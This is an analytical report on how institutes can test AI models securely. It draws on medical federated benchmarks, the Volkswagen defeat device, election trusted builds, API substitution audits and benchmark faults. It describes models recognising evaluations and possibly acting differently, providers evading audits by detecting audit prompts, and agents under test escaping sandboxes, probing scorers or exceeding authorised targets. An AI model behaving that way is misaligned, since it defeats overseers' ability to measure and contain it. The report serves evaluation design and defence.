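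Participants complained about thin documentation and uninformative error messages. Poor error messages matter more here than in other software because developers can't look at the scan that crashed their model.

The largest test was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge of 2022, which sent 41 models to 32 institutions. Five of the models came from teams in the contest and 36 from an earlier contest with the same training images (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*). Twenty-four of the institutions had contributed nothing to the training data. Adding their cases to the earlier contest's test set more than quadrupled the number of test cases.

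The models had to mark the parts of a brain tumour on MRI scans. Zenk and colleagues report how well they did this with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

*A* is the set of voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan) that an expert marked as tumour, and *B* is the set that the model marked. Suppose the expert marks 100 voxels, the model marks 80, and 72 voxels are in both sets. The score is 144 / 180 = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1. If the expert marks nothing and the model marks a single voxel, the score is 0, so a small mistake on an easy case can look like a complete failure.

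The models did well on average, but their performance dropped at some institutions, and even the top-ranked model failed on individual patients. Zenk and colleagues conclude that current methods may need adapting to each institution before wide use. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, gives an example from the same line of research of a model that reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. The average of 79% would have misled both institutions. Testing only at the first could have badly overestimated the model's accuracy at the second, even if the test data had stayed secret.

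The model may not account for all of such a gap. Doctors at different hospitals may draw the edge of a tumour differently, and only each hospital can look at its own labels. Differences in record-keeping add to the problem. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) points out that MedPerf has no complete system for translating hospitals' formats and terms into common ones, and leaves the work to each benchmark's preparation container.

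### Where privacy and fairness part

An offline container protects patient privacy and test secrecy equally well, but an API does not. Karargyris and colleagues want MedPerf to support closed models such as GPT-4 by having the container forward the hospital's data to a service that complies with medical privacy law. Patients would then have legal protection, but the test cases would reach an outside company's servers, and the company could see the whole test without breaking any privacy rule.

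*MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for medical language models, conceals even less. It either sends randomised questions to a developer's server or lets the developer download a selection and upload the answers. Only the correct answers stay hidden. The download option also lets a developer get human help with the answers, for instance from a doctor, a weakness NIST avoided in TrojAI by running the detectors itself. *MedBench v4* locks the version of each submission, but that can't stop a developer from changing the model behind its own server.

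The two kinds of secrecy also last for different lengths of time. Once NIST had finished with a set of TrojAI models, it could publish them and let outsiders check its labels. A hospital has to keep protecting a patient's scan even after the scan is no longer used in the benchmark, so outsiders may never be able to check that scan's label.

In August 2026, MLCommons and Google launched a version of MedPerf that protects the model as well as the data. It runs in Google's Confidential Space, on the same kind of machine as the Gemini pilot. Researchers have used it to test brain tumour models on private MRI scans from several countries. According to Mitchell, neither the hospitals nor Google can view the data or the model's code during the test.

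This fixes the largest weakness in the 2023 design. But that design kept scans on the hospital's own machines. Here they presumably travel to Google's cloud in encrypted form, and the hospital takes on the risks of enclaves, including that the cloud company can open the machine. The older design may still be better for a hospital concerned mainly with patient privacy.

Sending the model to the data works best for models like these tumour detectors, which are small, change rarely and take a standard kind of scan. A frontier model would need several expensive machines at every hospital. If its developer updated it monthly, 32 hospitals would have to approve a total of 384 runs a year to keep the scores current. The container would have to include the prompt and the harness along with the weights, and staff at every hospital would have to run them unchanged.

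### Cars that knew they were in a laboratory

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate that it meets federal emissions standards. In the standard test, a driver follows a published schedule of speeds with the car's driven wheels on rollers, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The schedule never varies, which makes results from different cars comparable but also makes the test very easy to recognise.

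Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software, which the law calls a defeat device, that detected official emissions tests. It monitored speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, among other things. The steering wheel hardly moves when a car is on rollers. When these readings matched the official test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which aggravate asthma and other lung diseases, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

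Researchers found the gap by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes the plan. The team drove set routes in California that covered a range of conditions, and drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested in a laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator.

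Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). One car exceeded the NOx standard on the road by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both had passed in CARB's laboratory. The third car, from a different manufacturer, mostly stayed within the standard on the road, which made it hard to blame the portable instruments for the other two cars' high readings.

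CARB owned the laboratory, employed the staff and had no reason to favour Volkswagen, but the company still cheated on its tests. Testing at the institute instead of on the developer's premises prevents the developer from tampering with the equipment or the results, but not from building a means of cheating into the product.

The road measurements didn't show that software caused the gap between laboratory and road emissions, since hills, traffic and cold weather can also raise a diesel's emissions. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the university's findings led the two agencies to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015 after the agencies demanded an explanation. The study had come out about sixteen months earlier.

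The agencies had leverage over Volkswagen because it couldn't sell new models without their approval. CARB's announcement covered about 482,000 cars. EPA's final count was about 590,000, including vehicles with larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, with another $1.5 billion in civil settlements. An institute that tests AI models under voluntary agreements can't threaten a developer with comparable consequences.

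### From the rollers to the road

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. It warned manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions a driver could reasonably expect to encounter, so they could no longer be sure what an official test would involve.

European regulators were already working on road tests. ICCT (2014) had collected measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, totalling more than 140 hours and 6,400 kilometres. On average the cars emitted about seven times the European limit for NOx, although a few emitted much less than the rest. European law has required a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory since September 2017 for new models and since September 2019 for all new cars. A driver takes the car, fitted with portable instruments, on town, country and motorway roads for 90 to 120 minutes.

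The rules at first let a diesel emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. The factor later fell to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams, and has since fallen again. Some margin is necessary because portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones.

Manufacturers can game road tests too. The rules set bounds on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can tune its cars to emit less within those bounds. Road results are also harder to interpret, because no two trips are alike. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) describes how the West Virginia team dealt with this in later work on diesel vehicles. The team drove a route on the road, then imitated it on the rollers with the same instruments. If the emissions still differ, the route and the equipment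 are unlikely to be the reason.

An AI system could contain a defeat device in several places. A developer's server can recognise the institute's account, and a container can detect that it has no network connection or that its input folder has the name given in NIST's instructions. An institute that gets the harness in readable form can search it for such checks, but it can't search the weights in the same way, and a model may learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone programming it to.

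The institute could come closest to a road test by buying access as an ordinary customer, sending requests like those of other customers and comparing the answers with those of the sealed snapshot. It wouldn't need the developer's help, just as the university didn't need Volkswagen's. But the institute should use only questions it doesn't need to keep secret, because the developer could see them.

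It would also need a lot of them. Volkswagen's cars exceeded the standard so grossly that the team needed only one of each model to see it. Suppose instead that a model gets about half of its questions right and the institute wants to detect a drop of 3 percentage points between the sealed snapshot and the public service. For 3 points to equal two standard errors, it has to send about 2,200 questions to each:

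$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2200}} \approx 0.015$$

Giving both the same questions would reduce the number.

Even a clear gap would have several possible explanations. The developer may have updated the model since the test, changed the hidden instructions it adds to customers' prompts, or cut the time the model spends reasoning to save money. These are ordinary business decisions, although a customer who relied on the sealed score would want to know about them. Volkswagen's cars had to meet legal emissions limits, but most AI services have no legal limit on errors, so an institute that found a gap might not be able to name a rule that the developer had broken.

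### The trusted build

Election officials need to know that the machine in a polling place runs the software a laboratory examined. The US Election Assistance Commission has a procedure for this called the trusted build. Federal certification is voluntary, but many states require it or something based on it. The manufacturer submits its source code and documentation to an accredited laboratory and pays for the testing.

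The laboratory compiles the voting machine's program itself instead of accepting a finished one from the manufacturer. It erases a computer, installs the operating system and compiler listed in the documentation, and records hashes of what it has installed. It then loads the source code that it reviewed, checks its hashes, and compiles it. The manufacturer's staff may watch and advise. The laboratory hashes the resulting files and makes the installation discs from them, and a copy goes into secure storage. These records provide evidence that the program that counts the votes was built from the reviewed code.

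The manufacturer must also give officials a way to check the machines they receive. A county can compute the hashes of the installed files and compare them with the official list. If one differs, the machine isn't running the certified software. The official should run the check from a separate device or disc, because a machine with altered software could display the hashes the official expects.

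Manufacturers install the laboratory's own output, so the hashes of an honest company's machines will match. NIST's face recognition test lacks this connection between prototype and product.

A matching hash covers only the files that somebody checked. In May 2021, the clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, let an unauthorised person attend the installation of a new trusted build, and copies of the system's hard drive later appeared online. The state barred the county from using the equipment because it could no longer tell who had had access to it. The certified software was genuine, but officials couldn't be sure of the settings, the passwords or the rest of the machine.

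### Trusted builds for models

An institute could follow most of this procedure for the software that runs a model. It could inspect the source code, build the container itself and publish the hash. But it would have to accept the weights as the developer delivered them, so the chain of evidence would begin with the finished weights. To produce the weights itself, as it would compile source code, the institute would have to repeat the training, which would be very expensive and require the developer's training data. Even then, the weights would probably come out slightly different.

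From that point on, open-weight models suit the method well. Like the county, a hospital that runs a downloaded model can check its copy against the hash on the institute's report in a few minutes, but customers who use an API have no file to check.

Voting software also changes slowly because a new version has to go back to a laboratory, and officials sometimes run old software for years while a security fix waits for approval. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks couldn't work like this, and its customers might be less safe if it did. The commission has a lighter procedure for changes too small to affect how the system works. An institute could do something similar by requiring a full retest for new weights and a shorter one for a new harness. Deciding which changes count as small would be hard, though, given how much a new harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3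 score.

Elections are a better precedent for prompts that change. The certified software stays the same from one election to the next, but officials load a new ballot definition each time, which lists the contests and candidates and where each appears on the ballot. The trusted build can't include this file because it doesn't exist yet when the build is made. Before each election, officials therefore feed in a stack of marked ballots with known totals and check that the machine counts them correctly.

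A hospital that writes its own prompt for a certified model could do the same by setting aside a few hundred cases with known answers and rerunning them whenever it changed the prompt or the tools. It would have to use its own cases, because the institute can't hand out its hidden questions to every customer. The test would be much smaller than the institute's, but it would measure the system the hospital actually uses.

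A voting machine, like a car in an emissions test, might detect that it is being tested, perhaps from the date on its clock. Many states guard against this by keeping paper ballots and counting a sample by hand after the election, which can reveal a wrong result whatever the software did. Some uses of AI allow a similar check. If a model classifies a scan as cancer, a biopsy may later show whether it was right, and the hospital can record how often it is. When a model drafts letters or gives advice, there may be no clear outcome to check its work against.

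## What each arrangement requires the parties to trust

Every way of testing AI models requires one party to trust another, because no check on these models is as complete as the one paper ballots provide in elections. Officials can use the ballots to check a count without trusting the machine that made it.

The table shows what protection each of five arrangements offers against five threats. Protection is technical if a cheat would have to defeat a barrier such as encryption or a missing network connection. It is contractual if a cheat would only have to break a promise, and absent if there is neither a barrier nor a promise. The library column is based on NIST's face recognition test, and the container column on TrojAI and the GenAI Text Challenge. The enclave column is based on the procedure that Trask and colleagues recommend, which is stricter than the one used in the Gemini pilot.

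| Threat | Compiled library | Offline container | API access | Downloaded weights | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Contractual, once NIST decrypts them | Contractual | Technical | Absent, as the weights are public | Technical, unless someone opens the machine |
| Exposure of the questions | Technical, plus a contractual ban on outside contact | Technical, except in calls to commercial models | Contractual at best | Technical | Technical, unless someone opens the machine |
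| Substitution of the model during the test | Technical | Technical, except in calls to commercial models | Contractual at best | Technical | Technical |
| False reporting of the score | Absent | Absent | Absent, but the developer has logs of the answers | Absent if the questions are hidden | Technical, if the enclave marks the answers and signs the score |
| Escape from the test environment | Contractual | Technical | Technical, if the tester confines the model's tools | Technical, if the tester confines the model | Absent, unless the parties add separate limits |

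These arrangements protect least against false reporting. An institute could publish a wrong score through dishonesty or, more probably, a bug in its marking code, and nobody without the questions could recompute it. A developer tested through its API can look up its model's answers, but one that handed over a container may have no record of them. An enclave could mark the answers itself and sign the score with the key from its attestation, but in the Gemini pilot AVERI's staff marked the answers after decrypting them, so the hardware did not protect against marking errors.

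API access protects the weights well, but somebody has to switch it off when the agreed period ends, even if a contract sets the date. Hurel and colleagues count testers' access that stays active after this period among the main security risks.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

The table covers only substitution during the test. None of the five arrangements prevents a developer from submitting one model and selling another.

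With open weights, users can compare their copy's hash with the one in the institute's report. The developer can help by publishing a signed release, which lists the model's name, version and file hash under the developer's digital signature. The signature matters because people often get weights from a hosting site or a colleague, and anyone who alters a file can easily post a new hash beside it.

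This hash check rejects some harmless changes. Many users run quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. A quantised copy has a different hash whether its answers have changed a lot or hardly at all.

Products with matching hashes can also differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards that block certain work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. A score for Mythos's hacking ability shows what the weights can do, but not what an ordinary Fable customer can get them to do. Anthropic states which of the two it used in each evaluation, and an institute would have to do the same.

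In the best-known mismatch of this kind, Meta promoted its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, in April 2025 with a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena. The site had ranked an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the weights Meta released. Meta's announcement called that version experimental, but many readers missed this, and the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer. The released version ranked far lower when the operators added it to the site.

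Chatbot Arena could have prevented the Maverick mismatch without an enclave. If it had accepted only model files and published their hashes, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen on the first day that it wasn't the model with the high score. The site could also have waited for the release and tested that version. Neither approach works for a model that customers can reach only through an API.

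### Comparing answers instead of files

An API customer can still compare the service's answers with those of a known copy of the model. The comparison has to be statistical because a model's words are sampled partly at random, so even identical copies will often answer the same prompt differently.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave an early method. The auditor sends a set of prompts to the service many times, does the same with a reference copy, and counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

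$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

where *P* is the set of reference answers, *Q* is the set from the service, and *k̄* is the average number of matching positions for a pair of answers drawn from the two sets in brackets. Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a mixed pair also matches in 12, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the two sources look the same. If a mixed pair matches in only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 could be luck, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times.

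With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test typically detected a quantised or watermarked model about 77% of the time. It could also detect light fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on computer code gave detectably different continuations of Wikipedia text, so retraining a model after an evaluation may detectably change even unrelated answers.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried the method on 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by more than if the provider had substituted another model. The companies weren't necessarily cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) allows for providers who serve the wrong model by accident, and a faulty sampling setting can also change the answers.

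*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that if the auditor's prompts look unusual, a dishonest provider can evade such tests by recognising those prompts and sending only them to the real model. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected when a car was being tested.

The provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. It scores each answer by how surprising it is to the model the customer is paying for:

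$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here *s* is a token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model assigns to it. *H* and *σ²* are the mean and variance of the surprisal if the claimed model had chosen the token itself. If an answer's tokens have a total surprisal of 40, and the model's own choices would average 25 with a standard deviation of 5, *z* is (40 − 25)/5 = 3.

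Honest providers use different temperatures and add their own hidden instructions, which tends to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore picks the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote some of the batch.

The researchers built 16 test cases from five substitutes for a Qwen model and three for a Gemma model, each tried with short and long answers. When about 20 of 200 requests went to the substitute, API-TAIL detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 cases. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected the substitute in the cases where the researchers compared the two methods, but Gao and colleagues designed their test for a different problem, and the researchers had set its threshold high enough to tolerate many legitimate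 settings. On 26 services that the researchers assumed were honest, API-TAIL's false alarm rate was at most 7%, which is low but too high to justify accusing a company based on one audit.

The method almost completely missed one substitute, the previous version of the Qwen model served from the developer's own platform. With ordinary requests, it never detected this substitute at a substitution rate of 10%, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. When another provider served the same model, the method detected it 69% of the time at the 10% rate. The way a provider runs a model can evidently affect the result as much as which model it runs.

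API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights to compute the probabilities, so the public can use it on Qwen but not on GPT-6 Astra. An institute with a sealed snapshot of a closed model could use it, which is a strong argument for letting an institute hold one. Without the weights, an auditor can still use Gao and colleagues' method to compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. That would reveal a change since the test, provided the earlier answers came from the tested model.

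### Models that recognise a test

Even if the institute tests exactly the model on sale, the model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Needham and others (2025) made an early systematic measurement using 1,000 transcripts from tests and ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and tests in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of replies that pointed to a test. They computed the same ROC-AUC that NIST used for TrojAI, which here is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, or 0.5 for guessing.

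The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors.

Li and colleagues asked models whether they were looking at a test, which doesn't show whether the models would have wondered without being asked. They therefore treat their figures as an upper limit, though they acknowledge that a model could also hide what it knows. The transcripts have faults too. In their comparison of real coding sessions, 11% of the variation in scores was due to which model had written the replies, so a model could be reacting partly to another model's writing style.

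Other researchers look for signs that models notice, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a company that tests for deceptive behaviour, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models.

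Counting models' remarks about being tested misses the models that notice a test but don't mention it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured how the internal values of six open-weight models changed between prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the difference as a detector. At the best layer of each model, the detector distinguished real conversations from an honesty test with an ROC-AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that the model took it for a test, and the detector's readings barely predicted which answers would contain one.

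Conversations and benchmark questions differ in many ways, so the detector may have been picking up partly on style, but Heidari and colleagues found that random detectors performed worse. In four of the models, they also pushed internal values towards the "evaluator" side, and at the strongest settings this made the models write about being tested more often. Anthropic likewise describes awareness in its Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

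Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one frontier model was misaligned (pursuing goals its developer hadn't intended), because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the test results unreliable.

Sealing the submission doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, because the model still has to read the questions. Hiding the questions from the developer has some value, because the developer can't train the model to recognise those particular questions. But a multiple-choice question looks like a test even if nobody has seen it before. Running the model in an offline container might make recognition easier, because the lack of network access is a clue.

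When a model detects signs that it is being tested, this distorts tests of behaviour more than most tests of skill. A model asked to count quantum dots has no obvious reason to answer differently in a test, unless it has an incentive to appear less capable than it is. A model asked to help with a crime may refuse because it detects signs of a test, or agree because it treats the scenario as fictional.

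More realistic tests would help. Li and colleagues describe an OpenAI method in which the tester takes a real conversation, deletes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. In their own experiments, replacing up to nine messages this way didn't remove the traces of the model that wrote the original. The developer also has most of the real conversations, so an institute that wanted the most realistic questions would have to get them from the company it was testing.

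An institute can at least measure how easily models recognise a test. Li and colleagues suggest publishing this measurement alongside the models' scores, and their method needs only API access. An institute that holds the weights can also examine the model's internal values, as Heidari and colleagues did.

### Keeping the model inside the test

Several times in 2026, AI agents under test reached computer systems outside the test. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the July incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It reported in August that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked, and less on stealing the answers.

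Most of the tests in the earlier sections give a model few opportunities of this sort. A face recognition library returns numbers, and a chatbot that can only write text can't open a file. Tools such as a command line or a web browser create the risk. If the tester supplies them, the model's actions usually take place on the tester's machines, even when the weights are on the developer's. An institute that relies on API access therefore has to confine the model's tools, just as one that holds the weights does.

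METR's finding suggests moving the marking code off the agent's machine first, because the agent may find it there. The institute can let the agent finish, copy its work to a machine the agent never had access to, and mark it there. NIST's GenAI rules come close to this, since a container can write only to a single folder.

An institute that holds several companies' weights has more to protect. A tested agent might reach a competitor's model on another machine, though for every arrangement the table lists only people or companies as the expected thieves. The institute should run each submission on its own machine, with no login details for any other, and wipe that machine afterwards.

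An enclave does little to contain a model, because it keeps the operator from seeing what runs inside but doesn't stop a program inside from reaching other systems. It can even make containment harder, since the encryption that hides the developer's weights also hides the model's activity from the operator's security software. The operator can still cut the network connection or turn the machine off, but the parties would have to include monitoring in the code they both approve.

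Cutting the internet connection is the easiest precaution, but some agents need the web to do their work. The institute can build imitation websites for them. This makes the test safer, but probably also easier to recognise as a test.

Developers are also training models to stay within bounds. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote a new test to see whether a model given a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only when tested. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be read together with the findings on evaluation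 awareness.

Institutes should therefore plan for agents to misbehave, whatever figures the developer reports. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model read files outside its test environment, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident. The institute and the developer also need to agree beforehand on who may stop a run, who warns an outside company if something reaches its systems, and who pays for any damage. A small institute may not have a security team on call at night, as a large developer does, and that could be a good reason to leave the model with the developer for the riskiest agent tests.

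### Faults that outsiders can't find

The discussion so far assumes that the hidden questions are good. Secrecy makes this hard for others to check, and public tests have turned out to contain more faults than their users realised.

SWE-bench Verified, which CAISI used on DeepSeek V4 Pro, is a set of 500 software repair problems. A model has to fix a real fault in a program and is judged by whether its fix passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

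Publishing the benchmark had therefore damaged it, but had also let others discover the damage. The faults also make high scores harder to interpret. A model can pass a faulty problem by happening to write what the tests require or by reproducing the original programmer's fix from memory, so a model that has memorized more fixes may outscore one that is better at repairing software.

CAISI's April evaluation came two months after the audit, so readers could allow for the faults in that part of its results. If PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, has similar faults, readers cannot find out. An honest institute has good reason to look for them, but fewer people can check an unpublished test than a public one, and they may share the blind spots of whoever wrote the questions.

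An institute can let outsiders check its hidden questions by publishing them once it has finished with them, as NIST planned to do with the TrojAI models. Before the test, it can publish a hash of the questions and answers combined with a long random number, which stops anyone from using the hash to confirm a guess. When it later releases everything, outsiders can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the answers in the meantime. If the institute has kept the models' replies, it can also mark them again without rerunning the models. The drawback is that a hospital may buy a model on the strength of a faulty score before the questions are released.

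Some questions, such as those that include patients' scans or ask about chemical weapons, can never be published. The institute can instead invite a few outside experts to inspect a random sample of them under a confidentiality agreement. If the experts check 100 questions and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the whole set are faulty, because a set with 3% faulty questions would pass such a check only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

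Each additional person who reads the test questions could leak them, and the people best qualified to judge a hard question may work for the companies being tested. Because of this risk, MLCommons didn't share the AILuminate prompts widely even within the working groups that wrote the marking criteria, as Trask and colleagues mention.

Inspection before the test isn't enough either. OpenAI had software developers screen the problems in SWE-bench Verified before its 2024 release, but they missed the faults that OpenAI's audit later found. Some faults are hard to see until a capable model gives a correct answer and the marking code rejects it. Outside experts should therefore inspect the problems again after the test, starting with those that the strongest models got wrong.
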